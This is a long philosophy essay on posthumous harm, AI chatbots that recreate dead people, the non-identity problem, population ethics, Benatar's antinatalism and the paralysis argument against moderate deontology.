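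Kultgen concludes that we should give up the idea of posthumous harm. He adds that a man a few hours from death, looking back on a wonderful life, could not reasonably fear that small harms after his death would make it not worth living. That fear does seem absurd, but it is less clear that death is what makes it absurd. If strangers secretly insulted a living person thousands of times a day, with no effect on her delightful life, it would be almost as odd to say that her life was not worth living. The problem may be adding up tiny unfelt harms without limit. A defender of posthumous harm doesn't have to do that, although Kultgen is right that nobody has given a good account of where to stop.

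### AI recreations of dead people

Companies now sell chatbots, synthetic voices and video avatars that imitate dead people, built from the messages, recordings and photographs they left. Recent papers object to some of these products on behalf of the dead and to others on behalf of the living, and the two kinds of objection often appear together.

Objections to chatbots that imitate the dead on the grounds of grief depend only on harm to survivors, so someone who agrees with Epicurus about death could still accept them. Researchers at the University of Cambridge warn that these chatbots could cause psychological harm and even "haunt" the people left behind. Spitale and Germani (2025), in *The Making of Digital Ghosts*, worry that mourners may become dependent on them, that young children may not understand that a parent has died, and that companies may exploit people in distress. They add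 that there is still little empirical research. Hatherley, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy*, think the risks might be manageable in a clinic, and that the avatars could extend exercises in which patients already imagine talking to the person they have lost.

A family's distress is also a harm to the living. In China, fans made an unauthorized AI video of the late singer Qiao Renliang, and his parents said it "exposed scars". *Ghostbots* describes a father who felt violated when he discovered a chatbot with the name and picture of his daughter, who had been murdered 18 years earlier. A companion article, *AI & the Deceased*, discusses the same kind of chatbot as a harm to survivors. The father's pain is enough to show that the chatbot harmed him, but the claim that it also harmed his daughter requires something like Pitcher and Feinberg's view.

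Claims about consent are harder to classify. Spitale and Germani think nobody should make such a recreation unless the person explicitly permitted it while alive. In *Governing Ghostbots* (2023), Harbinja, Edwards and McVey propose an enforceable "do not bot me" clause in wills. They also ask whether a recreation might harm the "antemortem persona" (quoted in Index on Censorship's *Do the dead have free expression*, 2025), which sounds much like Pitcher and Feinberg's living victim.

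If a company ignores such a clause, the case closely resembles the Manuscript. A desire theorist can say that the company harmed the person who wrote the clause, and Partridge can say that it wronged them. Taylor must deny both, but he could still support enforcement because it reassures people while they are alive. Most dead people left no such instruction, and many never imagined that anyone could make a chatbot of them. Desire theorists have less to say about these people, unless they can appeal to a more general wish for privacy. A rule that always requires permission would need another basis, such as a right over one's likeness.

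Dignity raises a similar question, because a recreation will say things the person never said, and users can make it say degrading things. Heathwood describes Barbara Baum Levenbook's view that degradation is bad for people even when they are unaware of it, which is one basis for objecting on the dead person's behalf. In *Welfare and Harm After Death* (2013), Levenbook argues that events affecting a person's welfare may occur after the person has ceased to exist, but she says her case for posthumous harm is incomplete.

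Some objections to inventing speech for the dead don't depend on whether the dead can be harmed. In 2025, the family of Chris Pelkey, whom a man had killed in a road-rage incident, arranged for an avatar of Pelkey to address the killer with forgiving words in an Arizona court. Spitale and Germani would rule out this use, because the experience of dying might have changed Pelkey's outlook and no record of his life could show how. A court has reason to care whether a statement is authentic even if nothing can now harm Pelkey.

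Privacy law generally protects only the living. The European Union's data protection regulation, for example, excludes the data of dead people. *Privacy law and the dead* defends a privacy claim on behalf of the deceased themselves, drawing on the philosopher David Boonin's arguments that we can harm and wrong the dead. It treats the survivors' claim as separate. The claim on behalf of the deceased depends on whether the dead can be harmed, or at least wronged. But a widow whose messages to her husband end up in a chatbot can complain about her own privacy.

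Permission from the dead person doesn't resolve every complaint from survivors. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Beloved Afterlives*, examined the public pages of 93 memorial, companion and voice- or likeness-copying services. For 82 services, information about consent or authority was missing or unclear, and the same number gave little guidance on how to object. Some of these services may have better procedures that they don't publish. Shi and DiFranzo argue that initial consent cannot settle who may later control a recreation, change it or shut it down.

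Michael Bommer was dying of cancer when he helped a company make an interactive version of himself and recorded 300 phrases for its voice. He welcomed the project, so the recreation doesn't go against his wishes as long as it stays within what he agreed to. His wife was unsure whether she would want to use it after his death.

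## Whether an act can harm the people it brings into existence

The writer in the Manuscript case had a whole life before the executor burned the novels. In the Early Child case, the person who might complain does not exist until the parent acts, and would never have existed if the parent had waited. Philosophers call this an identity-affecting choice because it changes which people will exist. Many people think the parent should have waited, but it is hard to say who has a complaint.

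### Why timing changes who is born

As the Early Child case showed, even a brief delay in conceiving almost certainly means a different sperm cell. After a month, the egg will be different too. In *The Non-Identity Problem*, Parfit (1984) claims that if your parents had not conceived you within a month of the actual date, you would in fact never have existed. He chooses a month to keep the claim uncontroversial. He also mentions a woman who liked to wonder who we would have been if our parents had married other people, and points out that the answer is "No one".

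Philosophers disagree about whether a person *could* have come from different cells. Parfit describes a view on which, if Plato's parents had been childless and another Greek couple had had a son who wrote *The Republic*, that son would have been Plato. But people who hold this view can agree that you would not have come from different cells if your own parents had waited to conceive, so the puzzle doesn't depend on resolving this disagreement.

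Even a small change, such as a new tax or power station, alters when people get home, whom they meet and when they conceive, and therefore which children they have. The effect spreads as those children meet and marry different people. Parfit thinks that a century or two after a community chooses between two major policies, nobody living there would have been born if it had chosen the other one. He asks how many of us could truly say that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

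### How the problem arises

Suppose a child conceived now would have a life worth 60 units, on a scale where any life above zero is worth having, and a child conceived in two years would have a life worth 80. The 20-unit difference is between two different people, which undercuts the natural objection that conceiving now leaves the child 20 units worse off. The child conceived now would otherwise not have existed, and a life worth 60 is not worse for that child than no life at all.

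The accounts of harm give different verdicts:

| Account of harm | Does conceiving now harm the child? |
|---|---|
| Being worse off than otherwise | No, because this child had no better alternative |
| Being in a listed bad state | Yes, if the hardship includes pain, disease or something else on the list |
| Falling below a minimum | Yes if the minimum for a life is 70, no if it is 50 |
| Being worse off than before, or badly off | Only if parts of the life are bad in themselves |
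| Undergoing a change for the worse | Conception changes nobody who already exists, though later hardships might count |
| Having one's well-being adversely affected | Unclear, since the account doesn't explain what an adverse effect is |

The theory of well-being makes less difference here than in the Manuscript case, because hedonists and desire theorists can both accept the figures of 60 and 80.

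Parfit's main example applies the same reasoning to a whole society. In Depletion, a community chooses between using up certain resources and conserving them. Compared with conservation, using them up would make the quality of life slightly higher for two centuries and then much lower for many centuries. The later people would still have lives worth living. But conservation would have changed who met whom, and when they conceived, so none of these people would have existed. Using up the resources therefore isn't worse for them, and it is slightly better for everyone who lives before them.

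These cases make it hard to believe all of the following:

1. The parent, or the community, acts wrongly.
2. An act is wrong only if it is bad for someone.
3. This act is bad for no one.

The non-identity problem is that any two of these claims can be true together, but all three cannot. The second claim, which philosophers call the person-affecting intuition, is plausible in ordinary life, where wrongdoing usually has a victim.

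Courts face the problem in "wrongful life" lawsuits, in which a child with a serious genetic disorder sues medical professionals who failed to warn the parents of the risk. The professionals could not have cured the disorder, but if they had warned the parents, the parents would probably have had a different child. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most courts have rejected the child's claim, because negligence law requires a victim who was made worse off. A similar argument can be made against reparations claims by descendants of enslaved people, who would probably not have been born without slavery. This argument doesn't undermine the judgment that slavery was wrong, since slavery had many victims who were alive at the time.

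### Accepting that nobody did wrong

David Boonin rejects the first claim. He thinks the parent makes the world go worse but does nothing wrong, because the act is worse for no one. The strongest support for this answer is how plausible the other two claims are. In his 2014 book, *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People*, Boonin looks for a flaw in the argument and does not find a convincing one. As quoted in *He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment and the non-identity problem*, he holds that someone who finds no convincing flaw should accept the conclusion instead of rejecting it merely because it seemed mistaken at first.

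Boonin also tries to make the conclusion easier to believe. Someone who unexpectedly receives fifty dollars and a convincing appeal from Oxfam could use the money to save a distant child's life. Most people think that giving would be better but that keeping the money isn't wrong. Perhaps, similarly, waiting to conceive would be better but conceiving now isn't wrong. He also suggests that we misjudge non-identity cases because a hard life usually means that somebody has been made worse off, and it is difficult to remember that in these cases nobody has.

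But Boonin's reasoning is much harder to accept in some cases than in the Early Child. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who, for $50,000, sign a contract to conceive a child and hand it over at birth to a rich man as a slave. The child's life is still worth living, and without the contract the couple would have conceived a different child or none. Boonin's reasoning also implies that a community may choose an energy policy that will kill tens of thousands of people centuries later, for a slightly higher standard of living now, if the victims would not otherwise have existed. Boonin calls this the "Even More Implausible Conclusion" and accepts it because he believes every other answer is worse.

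In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) replies that the Oxfam comparison raises a different question. Giving away money is a sacrifice, and people disagree about how much sacrifice morality can demand. If waiting would require no sacrifice from the parent, violate nobody's rights and have no other moral flaw, the parent has no such excuse for making things go much worse. This seems right, and it leaves Boonin relying on the person-affecting intuition, which is the claim in dispute. It is also doubtful that we are simply confused, since many philosophers have understood the argument for decades and still think Depletion is wrong.

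### Judging outcomes without asking who is in them

People who hold an impersonal view reject the second claim. They compare how well people's lives go in each outcome, whether or not they are the same people. In 1984, Parfit proposed a principle for cases where the same number of people would exist in either outcome. It holds that an outcome is worse if the people in it have less good lives than the people who could have existed instead. Creating someone whose life is worth 60 instead of someone else whose life would be worth 80 is therefore a loss of 20, even though no particular person is worse off.

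Parfit supports this approach with a choice between two medical programmes. If a pregnant woman has Condition J, her child will be disabled unless she has a simple treatment. If a woman conceives while she has Condition K, her child will have the same disability. Condition K has no treatment but disappears within two months. One programme would test pregnant women for J and treat them. The other would test women planning a pregnancy for K and advise those who have it to wait. There is money for only one programme, and either would result in 1,000 children a year being born without the disability.

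Cancelling the pregnancy tests would be worse for 1,000 children, whom doctors could have cured, but cancelling the preconception tests would be worse for no one, because women who waited to conceive would have had different children. Parfit still judges the two programmes equally worthwhile, and calls this the No-Difference View. Others think effects on future people matter in both cases but matter more when a particular person is worse off.

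The Zika virus creates a real version of this choice, because infection during pregnancy can seriously damage a child's brain. Mosquito control protects children who would exist anyway, while contraception lets women postpone pregnancy and have different children later. In *Is the non-identity problem relevant to public health and policy?*, Doolabh, Caviola and colleagues (2019) asked readers of the online magazine *Aeon* to choose between the two and received 763 complete responses. Most preferred mosquito control, but 66% of them, and 95% of those who preferred contraception, said that non-identity had not influenced their choice.

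In a separate thought experiment about an act that would lower the quality of life of future people, most respondents called the act wrong, harmful and blameworthy, although it would make no particular person worse off. Doolabh and colleagues conclude that the respondents either misunderstood the problem or don't think of harm as making someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. The respondents were educated volunteers, 47% of whom had studied philosophy at university, so other people might answer differently. An impersonal theorist would agree that the act is wrong but not necessarily that it is harmful, because on an impersonal theory an act can be wrong without harming anyone.

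The difficulty for impersonal views is that most choices about the future also affect how many people there will be. The simplest extension adds up everyone's well-being and prefers the larger total. Compare two possible populations:

- A million people, each with a life worth 1,000 units, for a total of one billion.
- A hundred billion people, each with a life worth 1 unit, for a total of 100 billion.

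According to the total view, the second population is better, though every life in it is barely worth living. Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion, and compared it to a heap of bottles that holds the greatest mass of milk though each bottle contains a single drop. On a smaller scale, the total view can imply that a couple must keep having children even when each new child makes life much worse for the others.

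Taking the average avoids this, but it also has strange results. It counts the birth of a very happy child as a change for the worse if everyone else is slightly happier. If everyone's life is a torment worth −100, adding people whose lives are worth −80 raises the average and so counts as an improvement.

Another approach sets a critical level above zero and subtracts it from the value of each life before adding the values up. With a level of 10, adding a hundred people whose lives are worth 5 changes the total by 100 × (5 − 10) = −500. Adding one person with a life worth −100 changes it by only −110. The theory therefore ranks adding the tormented person above adding a hundred people who are glad to be alive. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this kind of result the sadistic conclusion.

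Some philosophers answer that the repugnant conclusion is not repugnant, or that almost every credible theory implies some version of it. Someone who only wants to explain the Early Child case can accept only Parfit's same-number principle, which doesn't imply the repugnant conclusion. But that principle doesn't apply to policies that change the size of the population, as most large policies would.

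### Harm or wrong without being worse off

Other philosophers keep the person-affecting intuition and reject the third claim, that the act is bad for no one. If causing pain or disability is enough to count as harm, as Harman and Shiffrin hold, the parent may harm the child even while giving it a life worth having. Harman (2004), in *Can we harm and benefit in creating?*, considers a policy that permits radioactive waste and so pollutes the future and changes who lives in it. On this view, the act has a victim, and people's actual suffering matters.

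Parfit's main objection compares two women. Any child Sarah conceives will have a disease that causes no trouble until it kills at forty. Clare's child will have the same disease if she conceives now, but if she waits two months, she will have a different child who will live to eighty. Most people think that it is permissible for Sarah to have a child but that Clare should wait. Yet if Clare doesn't wait, she does exactly the same thing to her child as Sarah does to hers. Parfit concludes that the wrongness of Clare's act can't come from what it does to her child and must have something to do with the other child she could have had.

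A defender of non-comparative harm could reply that both women harm their children but only Sarah has a good justification, because she can't have a child without the disease and Clare can. This reply is reasonable, but a defender who gives it concedes part of Parfit's point, because whether Clare acted wrongly now depends partly on a child she never has.

An act can violate someone's rights whether or not it harms them. James Woodward describes an airline agent who refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes and kills everyone aboard, so the refusal saves Smith's life, but it still wrongs him. In the same way, the couple in Kavka's story may wrong their child by violating a right not to be a slave. J. David Velleman, in *Persons in Prospect*, argues for a more general right to be born into good enough circumstances. He holds that a child doesn't give up that right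 by being glad to be alive.

Parfit thinks a child who has a bad start in life might waive the right to a good one. A man whose mother had been fourteen when he was born wrote angrily to *The Times* after a British politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. He wrote that his early years had been hard but his life was now well worth living, and he resented the suggestion that it would have been better if he had never been born. If someone objected that his mother's choice violated his right to a good start, he could reply that he waived that right. But not everyone would waive it, and the slave child might have good reason not to.

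Appealing to the child's rights may also count too many acts as wrong. Suppose a couple are enslaved, and any child they have will be a slave. Their child has the same right to freedom as the child in Kavka's story, but few people would accuse these parents of wrongdoing. Hallie Liberto answers that Kavka's couple exploit their child for money and the enslaved couple don't. This handles both cases well, though it wouldn't cover a wasteful policy from which nobody gained.

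The objection to Depletion is even harder to explain in terms of rights. In one version, the people living two centuries later are worse off than the different people who would have lived under conservation, but much better off than we are now. It is hard to think of a right that they lack. Parfit thinks the objection must be about how much good the community could have done, which again means comparing these people with people who never exist.

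Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, rely on the idea that an act can harm or wrong someone without leaving them worse off, citing Harman, Woodward and Shiffrin. They apply it to AI systems capable of well-being. In their example, a company builds Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain, then causes her suffering, deceives her and rewrites her goals to make her safe and useful. They argue that creating her may itself wrong her, partly because the company foresees these harms and doesn't inflict them for her benefit. The company could reply that her life is good on balance and that, given the need for safety testing, the realistic alternative was not to create her at all. Bradley and Saad answer that benefits don't erase wrongs, just as supporting a colleague's pay rise doesn't justify punching her. The comparison is imperfect, because the colleague would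 have existed without the pay rise. But some of their other charges avoid this problem, at least if the company could have built the same Emma and then told her the truth.

Some philosophers look instead at the parent's attitude. David Wasserman thinks a parent who never considers the hardships a child will face wrongs the child, but a parent who carefully weighs them against what will make the child's life worth living may not. This view fits many reactions to real parents. It also implies that a thoughtful parent may choose to have the less happy of two possible children, which people who think Clare ought to wait will find hard to accept.

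### Reading "the child" as a role

The parent's friends would say, "Wait, and your child will have a better start." Here "your child" can mean whoever turns out to be the parent's child, rather than a particular person. Philosophers call this a *de dicto* reading. In the same way, a landlord who neglects a flat makes things worse for next year's tenant, whoever that is. On the *de dicto* reading, conceiving now makes "the child" 20 units worse off, because the person in that role has a life worth 60 instead of 80.

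In *Defending the de dicto approach to the non-identity problem*, Räsänen (2023) considers parents choosing between an embryo that would become a blind child and one that would become a sighted child. Räsänen argues that parents who choose the first embryo harm their child, whoever that will be. The approach fits how people prepare for parenthood. A couple who save money and give up smoking before conceiving do it for their child, although there is no particular child yet.

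Parfit grants that the statement about "her child" has a true reading but denies that it explains the objection. He compares it to saying that a general always makes his side the winning side. This is a sign of skill if he wins battles, but not if he changes sides whenever he is about to lose. Similarly, someone who leaves a sick husband and marries a healthy man has made "her husband" healthier without improving anybody's health. The role reading may describe a duty of prospective parents, but it doesn't show that the child who is born was harmed, because it compares that child with a different one who could have been born instead.

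### Parfit's wide principle

In his 2017 paper, which he sent to a journal marked "unfinished" the day before he died, Parfit says he made a bad mistake in 1984 by suggesting an impersonal solution to the non-identity problem. He argues that we can explain the problem by what is good for people, provided we accept that coming to exist with a good life is a benefit. Most benefits leave someone better off than they would have been, but Parfit denies that this is what makes them benefits. In his view, a friendship and a good life are both good for a person because of what they are like.

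His Wide Principle holds that one outcome is in one way worse than another if it is less good for people, even if it is worse for nobody. The child born early receives a benefit of 60, while a different child born later would have received 80. The principle gives the same result for Clare, and it permits Sarah to have her child.

Parfit also gives an example to show what goes wrong if we only ask who would be worse off:

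| Outcome | Who exists, and how long they live | Total years |
|---|---|---|
| D | Mary 70, Kate 50 | 120 |
| E | Kate 60, Ruth 25 | 85 |
| F | Ruth 30, Jill 10 | 40 |

Kate, the only person in both D and E, does better in E, and Ruth, the only person in both E and F, does better in F. A principle that considers only whether anyone would be worse off therefore favours E over D and F over E, although the lives get much shorter overall. The Wide Principle favours D because it also counts Mary's seventy years.

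To avoid the repugnant conclusion, Parfit gives the principle two parts. An outcome is in one way better if it benefits people more in total, and in another way better if it benefits each person more. The hundred billion people at level 1 receive 100 times as much in total as the million people at level 1,000, but each receives one-thousandth as much. Parfit thinks the difference per person matters more, so he judges the outcome with a million people to be better.

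In *On Parfit's Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle*, Masny (2019) shows that this only postpones the conclusion. If the larger population grows to ten trillion, its total becomes 10,000 times greater, while each life is still only 1,000 times less good. If a tenfold advantage was enough to make the outcome with the million people better before, it should be enough to make the outcome with the ten trillion better now.

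If the principle always gave priority to the benefit for each person, one person at level 80 would be better than a million at level 79, which is absurd. Under another version, a larger total never outweighs lives more than ten times worse. Masny tests this version with three populations: a thousand people at level 100, a million at level 10 and a billion at level 1. The million are better than the thousand, and the billion are better than the million, because each step multiplies the total by 100 and makes lives only ten times worse. But the thousand are better than the billion, whose lives are a hundred times worse. Parfit can't accept this circle, because he believes that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second better than a third, the first must be better than the third.

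Masny doesn't think this is a reason to abandon the principle. On the total view, more than a billion lives at level 1 would outweigh the million, whereas under this principle it takes ten trillion, and the principle at least gives weight to how good each life is. That seems a fair defence, though it means accepting a milder form of what Parfit hoped to avoid. The principle is also less personal than its name suggests. It explains the objection to the parent's choice by a benefit to a child who never exists, and it doesn't imply that the early child was harmed.

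### An unsettled debate

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, revised in 2024, still describes the problem as unsolved. Keeping the person-affecting intuition seems to make our duties to future people far too easy to satisfy, but rejecting it seems to require us to create more happy people, even if others are made much worse off. According to the entry, neither result is remotely plausible, and the solution may involve looking more closely at the intuition and the assumptions that go with it.

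Meacham, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, develops a person-affecting view meant to solve the non-identity problem without the repugnant conclusion. It treats people in one outcome as having counterparts in another, even if the two came from different cells. Such approaches may stretch the idea of a person's interests too far. It is hard to believe that a child my father had with someone else, years before my birth, could in any useful sense have been me. Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, uses imaginary cases in which one person splits into two to argue that person-affecting views in general either face versions of the same problems as impersonal ones or are not very person-affecting.

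Melinda Roberts thinks the problem partly rests on a mistake about probability. Suppose Harry lives three centuries after a community chooses Depletion. He would almost certainly not have existed under conservation, but just before the choice, his chance of existing was tiny under Depletion too. Suppose it was one in a billion under either policy, and that his life would be worth 60 under Depletion and 80 under conservation. His expected well-being was then 60 billionths of a unit under Depletion and 80 billionths under conservation, so conservation was the better prospect for him.

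Roberts also points out that no law of nature prevented the community from conserving resources while every later couple still conceived at exactly the moment they actually did. Harry could therefore have had a better life, although he almost certainly wouldn't have. This makes it possible to call him a victim, but only by comparing his life with what could have happened, whereas the ordinary comparative account uses what would have happened.

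The argument helps much less with the Early Child. A couple who wait two years will conceive from a different egg, so the chance that they will have the same child is practically zero. Roberts and Wasserman suggest that where a burden is truly unavoidable for a particular child, as with some genetic disorders, it is less clear that the parents did anything wrong. That would give both Clare and the parent in the Early Child case a fairly good defence.

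## Whether preventing a person from existing harms anyone

In the Early Child case, a child exists and has a hard life, but in the Empty Cradle, a pollutant makes a couple infertile, and the happy child they would otherwise have had never exists. Three losses are easy to confuse here. The couple wanted a family and can't have one, the world contains one fewer happy life than it might have, and some would say the child has missed out on a whole life.

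The couple's loss is the least puzzling. They are worse off than they would have been, they don't get what they wanted, and infertility impairs the body, so they are victims under nearly every account of harm. A court could award them damages without deciding anything about the child.

### The missing victim

On most accounts, preventing a child from existing doesn't harm the child. Nobody is in pain or ill, as Harman's list requires, and nobody has undergone the inner change that Belshaw looks for. The comparative account requires a level of well-being for the child in both outcomes, so it implies a harm only if we score never existing as zero. The arguments for posthumous harm don't apply either, because they require a victim who was once alive.

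It is also hard to say which child the victim would be. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, estimate that any of about 200 million sperm might fertilize an egg on a given occasion. If never existing were a harm, every successful conception would harm nearly 200 million possible children. Counting only the child who would have been born may not solve the problem, because there may be no fact about which child that is.

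Preventing a person from existing may be bad even if it harms no one. On the total view, a missing happy life is a loss even if nobody suffers it. People who dislike that view often say that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions John Broome's argument against one version of this idea, which holds that adding someone within a certain range of well-being leaves the world exactly as good as before. Suppose the couple could have had no child, a child with a life worth 50, or the same child with a life worth 80. If each of the last two outcomes is exactly as good as having no child, they must be exactly as good as each other, yet the child is plainly better off at 80.

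So at least one of those lives changes how good the world is. A defender of neutrality can instead say that the outcomes with and without the child are not precisely comparable, which avoids the contradiction but gives up the simple claim that they are equally good.

Perhaps the best argument that something was lost is Parfit's late view that a good life benefits the person who has it. On this view, the pollutant prevented a large benefit, although it deprived no one of it. This seems a reasonable description of what went wrong. The drawback is that the view also gives people some reason to create happy children, and with enough of them it leads back towards the repugnant conclusion.

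### The procreation asymmetry

Most people believe that a couple should not conceive a child who would live briefly and in agony. Most also believe that a couple who would have a happy child may stay childless, and not only because pregnancy and parenthood are burdensome. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry, the view that there is strong reason not to create miserable people but little or no reason to create happy ones.

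It is easy to believe both that we have a reason not to create a miserable child and that we have no similar reason to create a happy one, but the obvious arguments for one claim tend to undermine the other. If the miserable child's suffering is a reason against creating that child, the happy child's enjoyment should be a reason in favour of creating the happy one. We can't explain the difference by saying that a happy child who never exists won't miss the enjoyment, because a miserable child who never exists won't feel any relief either.

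A better defence is that only the miserable child could complain. If the couple create that child, the child has a terrible life, but if they don't create the happy child, nobody's life goes badly because of their choice. This fits the person-affecting intuition that a wrong act must be bad for someone. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats that intuition as only a necessary condition for wrongness. It can therefore explain why the childless couple did nothing wrong, but not, by itself, why creating the miserable child is wrong. To explain that, we also need to say that a life can be bad for someone without being worse for them than an alternative, and then it is natural to say that a life can be good for someone in the same way.

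Happy lives raise a further problem because they all contain some pain. If pain counts against creating a person and pleasure counts for nothing, the child's interests count against every birth. A defender can reply that pleasure offsets pain within a life but doesn't give anyone a reason to start that life. A life with 100 units of good and 40 of bad would then give no reason for or against creating it. But a life worth 80 would give no more reason to create it than a life worth 60, so the parent in the Early Child case would have no reason to wait. The defender could add a rule that people who are going to have a child anyway should have the one with the better life. This rule gives the right answer, but it looks ad hoc.

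### Benatar's argument

The philosopher David Benatar accepts the conclusion that this patching tries to avoid. In a 2006 book, he argued that coming into existence is always a harm, on the basis of four judgments:

| | If the person exists | If the person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Bad | Its absence is good, though nobody enjoys it |
| Pleasure | Good | Its absence is not bad, because nobody misses it |

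In the first row, never existing is better than existing. In the second, Benatar thinks existing has no real advantage, because the person who never exists lacks nothing. He compares someone who often falls ill but recovers quickly with someone who never falls ill. Quick recovery is good for the first person, but the second is no worse off without it. It follows that even a delightful life would have been better not started if it contained a single pinprick.

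A harm that small might not make having children wrong, so Benatar also argues that most lives are much worse than people think. People forget minor discomforts, adapt to bad conditions and compare themselves with others who are no better off. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) summarizes the argument as holding that procreation is impermissible because most lives are very bad and staying childless is not bad in any respect. Benatar accepts that it would be better, other things being equal, if humanity died out. He does not conclude that living people should die, because they have interests that death would thwart.

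Critics have mostly attacked the top right cell of the table. It is unclear how the absence of pain can be good if it is good for nobody. If it is good because the world is better without pain, the world should also be worse without pleasure, and the cell below should read "bad". If it is good judged by the interests of the person who might have existed, those interests presumably include pleasure too.

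Benatar answers that his four judgments explain things most of us believe. For example, we feel sorry for people suffering in a distant country, but we don't grieve for the happy people missing from an uninhabited island. A critic can explain these reactions equally by saying that the absence of pain is merely not bad, just like the absence of pleasure. On that view, never existing has no advantage over a good life, and whether coming into existence is a harm depends on how good the life is.

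The usual reply is that most people are glad to be alive. Benatar thinks optimism distorts such reports, and it probably does to some extent. But even if people overrate their lives, it doesn't follow that their lives are very bad. The table doesn't help either, because it doesn't measure how much pain or pleasure a life contains.

### Counting harms for more than benefits

D'Alessandro describes an argument against procreation that doesn't rely on Benatar's gloomy view of life. The argument starts from deontology, the family of moral theories on which some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best results overall. Strict versions forbid killing one innocent person even to save a million, while on moderate versions the reasons against harming are only much stronger than the reasons for benefiting.

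The philosopher Philippa Foot's rescue case, which MacAskill and Mogensen discuss, shows why people find the moderate version attractive. A driver is hurrying to save five people from the tide, and the only route is a narrow path blocked by someone who can't move. Most people think the driver may not run that person over, even though five lives would easily outweigh one if harms and benefits counted equally.

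The argument against procreation then has five steps:

1. Procreation causes someone to exist who will experience pains and pleasures.
2. Causing pains, or helping to cause them, is a way of harming, and causing pleasures is a way of benefiting.
3. Harmful acts are impermissible unless their benefits are dramatically greater than their harms.
4. The expected benefits of procreation to the person created are not dramatically greater than the harms.
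5. Procreation is therefore impermissible.

Suppose a life will contain 100 units of good and 40 of bad. Most people would call this a good life, since the balance is 60. If harms count double, the bad weighs 80 and the parents may have the child. If harms count triple, it weighs 120 and they may not. In general, where G is the good in a life, B is the bad and *w* is the weight on harms, procreation is permissible only if:

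G > *w* × B

For this life the limit is *w* = 2.5. Nothing about the life has to change for the verdict to change.

The second step is the easiest to resist. Someone who holds the comparative account will deny that the parents harm the child at all. But the step is natural for anyone who shares Harman and Shiffrin's view of harm. Many deontologists share that view, partly because it lets them say that the parent in the Early Child case harms the child.

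The weighting also might not apply within a single life. In the rescue case, one person dies so that others can live, whereas a child's pleasures and pains belong to the same person. Parents take children skiing without believing that the fun must outweigh the bruises several times over. Shiffrin's falling gold case suggests an answer, since the islander gets both the injury and the money, and Shiffrin still thinks the donor needed his consent. Several philosophers have argued against procreation on this ground, because nobody can ask a child's permission before conception and staying childless violates nobody's rights. But children can't give fully informed consent to skiing either, so a defender of this view has to explain why parents may decide for them about skiing but not about being conceived.

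### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen apply the weighting of harms to almost everything people do. Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, which can change when some of them conceive and therefore who is born. Some of the people who exist because of the drive will cause fatal car accidents, and others will prevent them. MacAskill and Mogensen concede that one trip might not change any conception, but they think a significant risk of doing so is enough.

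They compare this to rolling a pair of enchanted dice. A low roll saves a life and a high roll kills someone, and the player receives a dollar either way. Most deontologists would refuse to play, because the chance of saving a life doesn't make up for the chance of killing.

The argument also uses the common view that doing harm is worse than merely allowing it. Suppose each harm a person does has a weight of 3, while each harm they merely allow and each benefit they cause or allow has a weight of 1. Suppose also that a thousand distant harms and a thousand distant benefits will follow whether the person drives or stays at home.

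| Choice | Benefits | Harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | 1,000 | 3 × 1,000, because the driver does them | −2,000 |
| Sit still | 1,000 | 1 × 1,000, because the person only allows them | 0 |

No bag of groceries is worth 2,000 units, so the person should sit still, and the same goes for nearly every other activity.

The two sides of the calculation would balance if benefits also counted triple when someone actively provides them. MacAskill and Mogensen reject this with a case about a single vial of medicine. You can use it to save one person, or let someone else use it to save five. You should clearly let the other person save the five, which would be hard to explain if benefits counted for so much more when you provided them yourself.

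MacAskill and Mogensen consider it absurd to conclude that people should sit still, and they argue that moderate deontology needs revising because it leads there. Their argument relies mainly on what the new people do to others, many of whom would have existed anyway, and doesn't assume that creating people harms them. So the non-identity problem doesn't block the argument, at least until the effects have spread so far that everyone affected would not have existed without the drive. MacAskill and Mogensen expect that to take hundreds or thousands of years.

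MacAskill and Mogensen use the example of an arms trader to answer the objection that a driver doesn't count as *doing* harm that passes through other people's choices. The trader sells weapons to a brutal dictator, who chooses to use them and could have bought them elsewhere, but the sale still seems to make the trader an active party to the killing. Another objection is that sitting still can sometimes be a way of doing harm. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone who can't breathe under your weight, you seem to kill them by staying put. MacAskill and Mogensen aren't sure what makes this case special, but they think inactivity normally counts as allowing harm.

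The solution they favour is to devote one's life to improving the very long-term future, so that the expected distant benefits are large enough to justify acting. Deontologists would then avoid paralysis, but their morality would be about as demanding as the one they criticize consequentialists for holding.

### Unruh's reply

*Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* (Unruh, 2020) offers a solution with fewer drawbacks, starting with an example. Ann does something wrong if she puts a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge where it is likely to fall on the traffic. But suppose a rock is already there, and she swaps it for another that is equally likely to fall, though probably at a different moment. If the new rock hits someone, Ann's action will have caused the injury, but before it falls, no driver is in more danger than if she had left the old rock alone.

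Unruh thinks everyday actions resemble the swap. For any person living two hundred years from now, your drive to the supermarket is as likely to prevent an early death as to cause one, so it doesn't raise anyone's risk. The special reason against doing harm is then much weaker. *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023), the published version, says that in such cases the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. In the table above, the weight of 3 would fall to 1, and driving would no longer be worse than sitting still.

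MacAskill and Mogensen anticipated this kind of reply and object to it with a case from Frances Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance that will automatically run over a pedestrian whenever stopping would cause a greater number of patients on board to die. Everyone in town would have a better chance of survival with the ambulance, but buying it still seems wrong.

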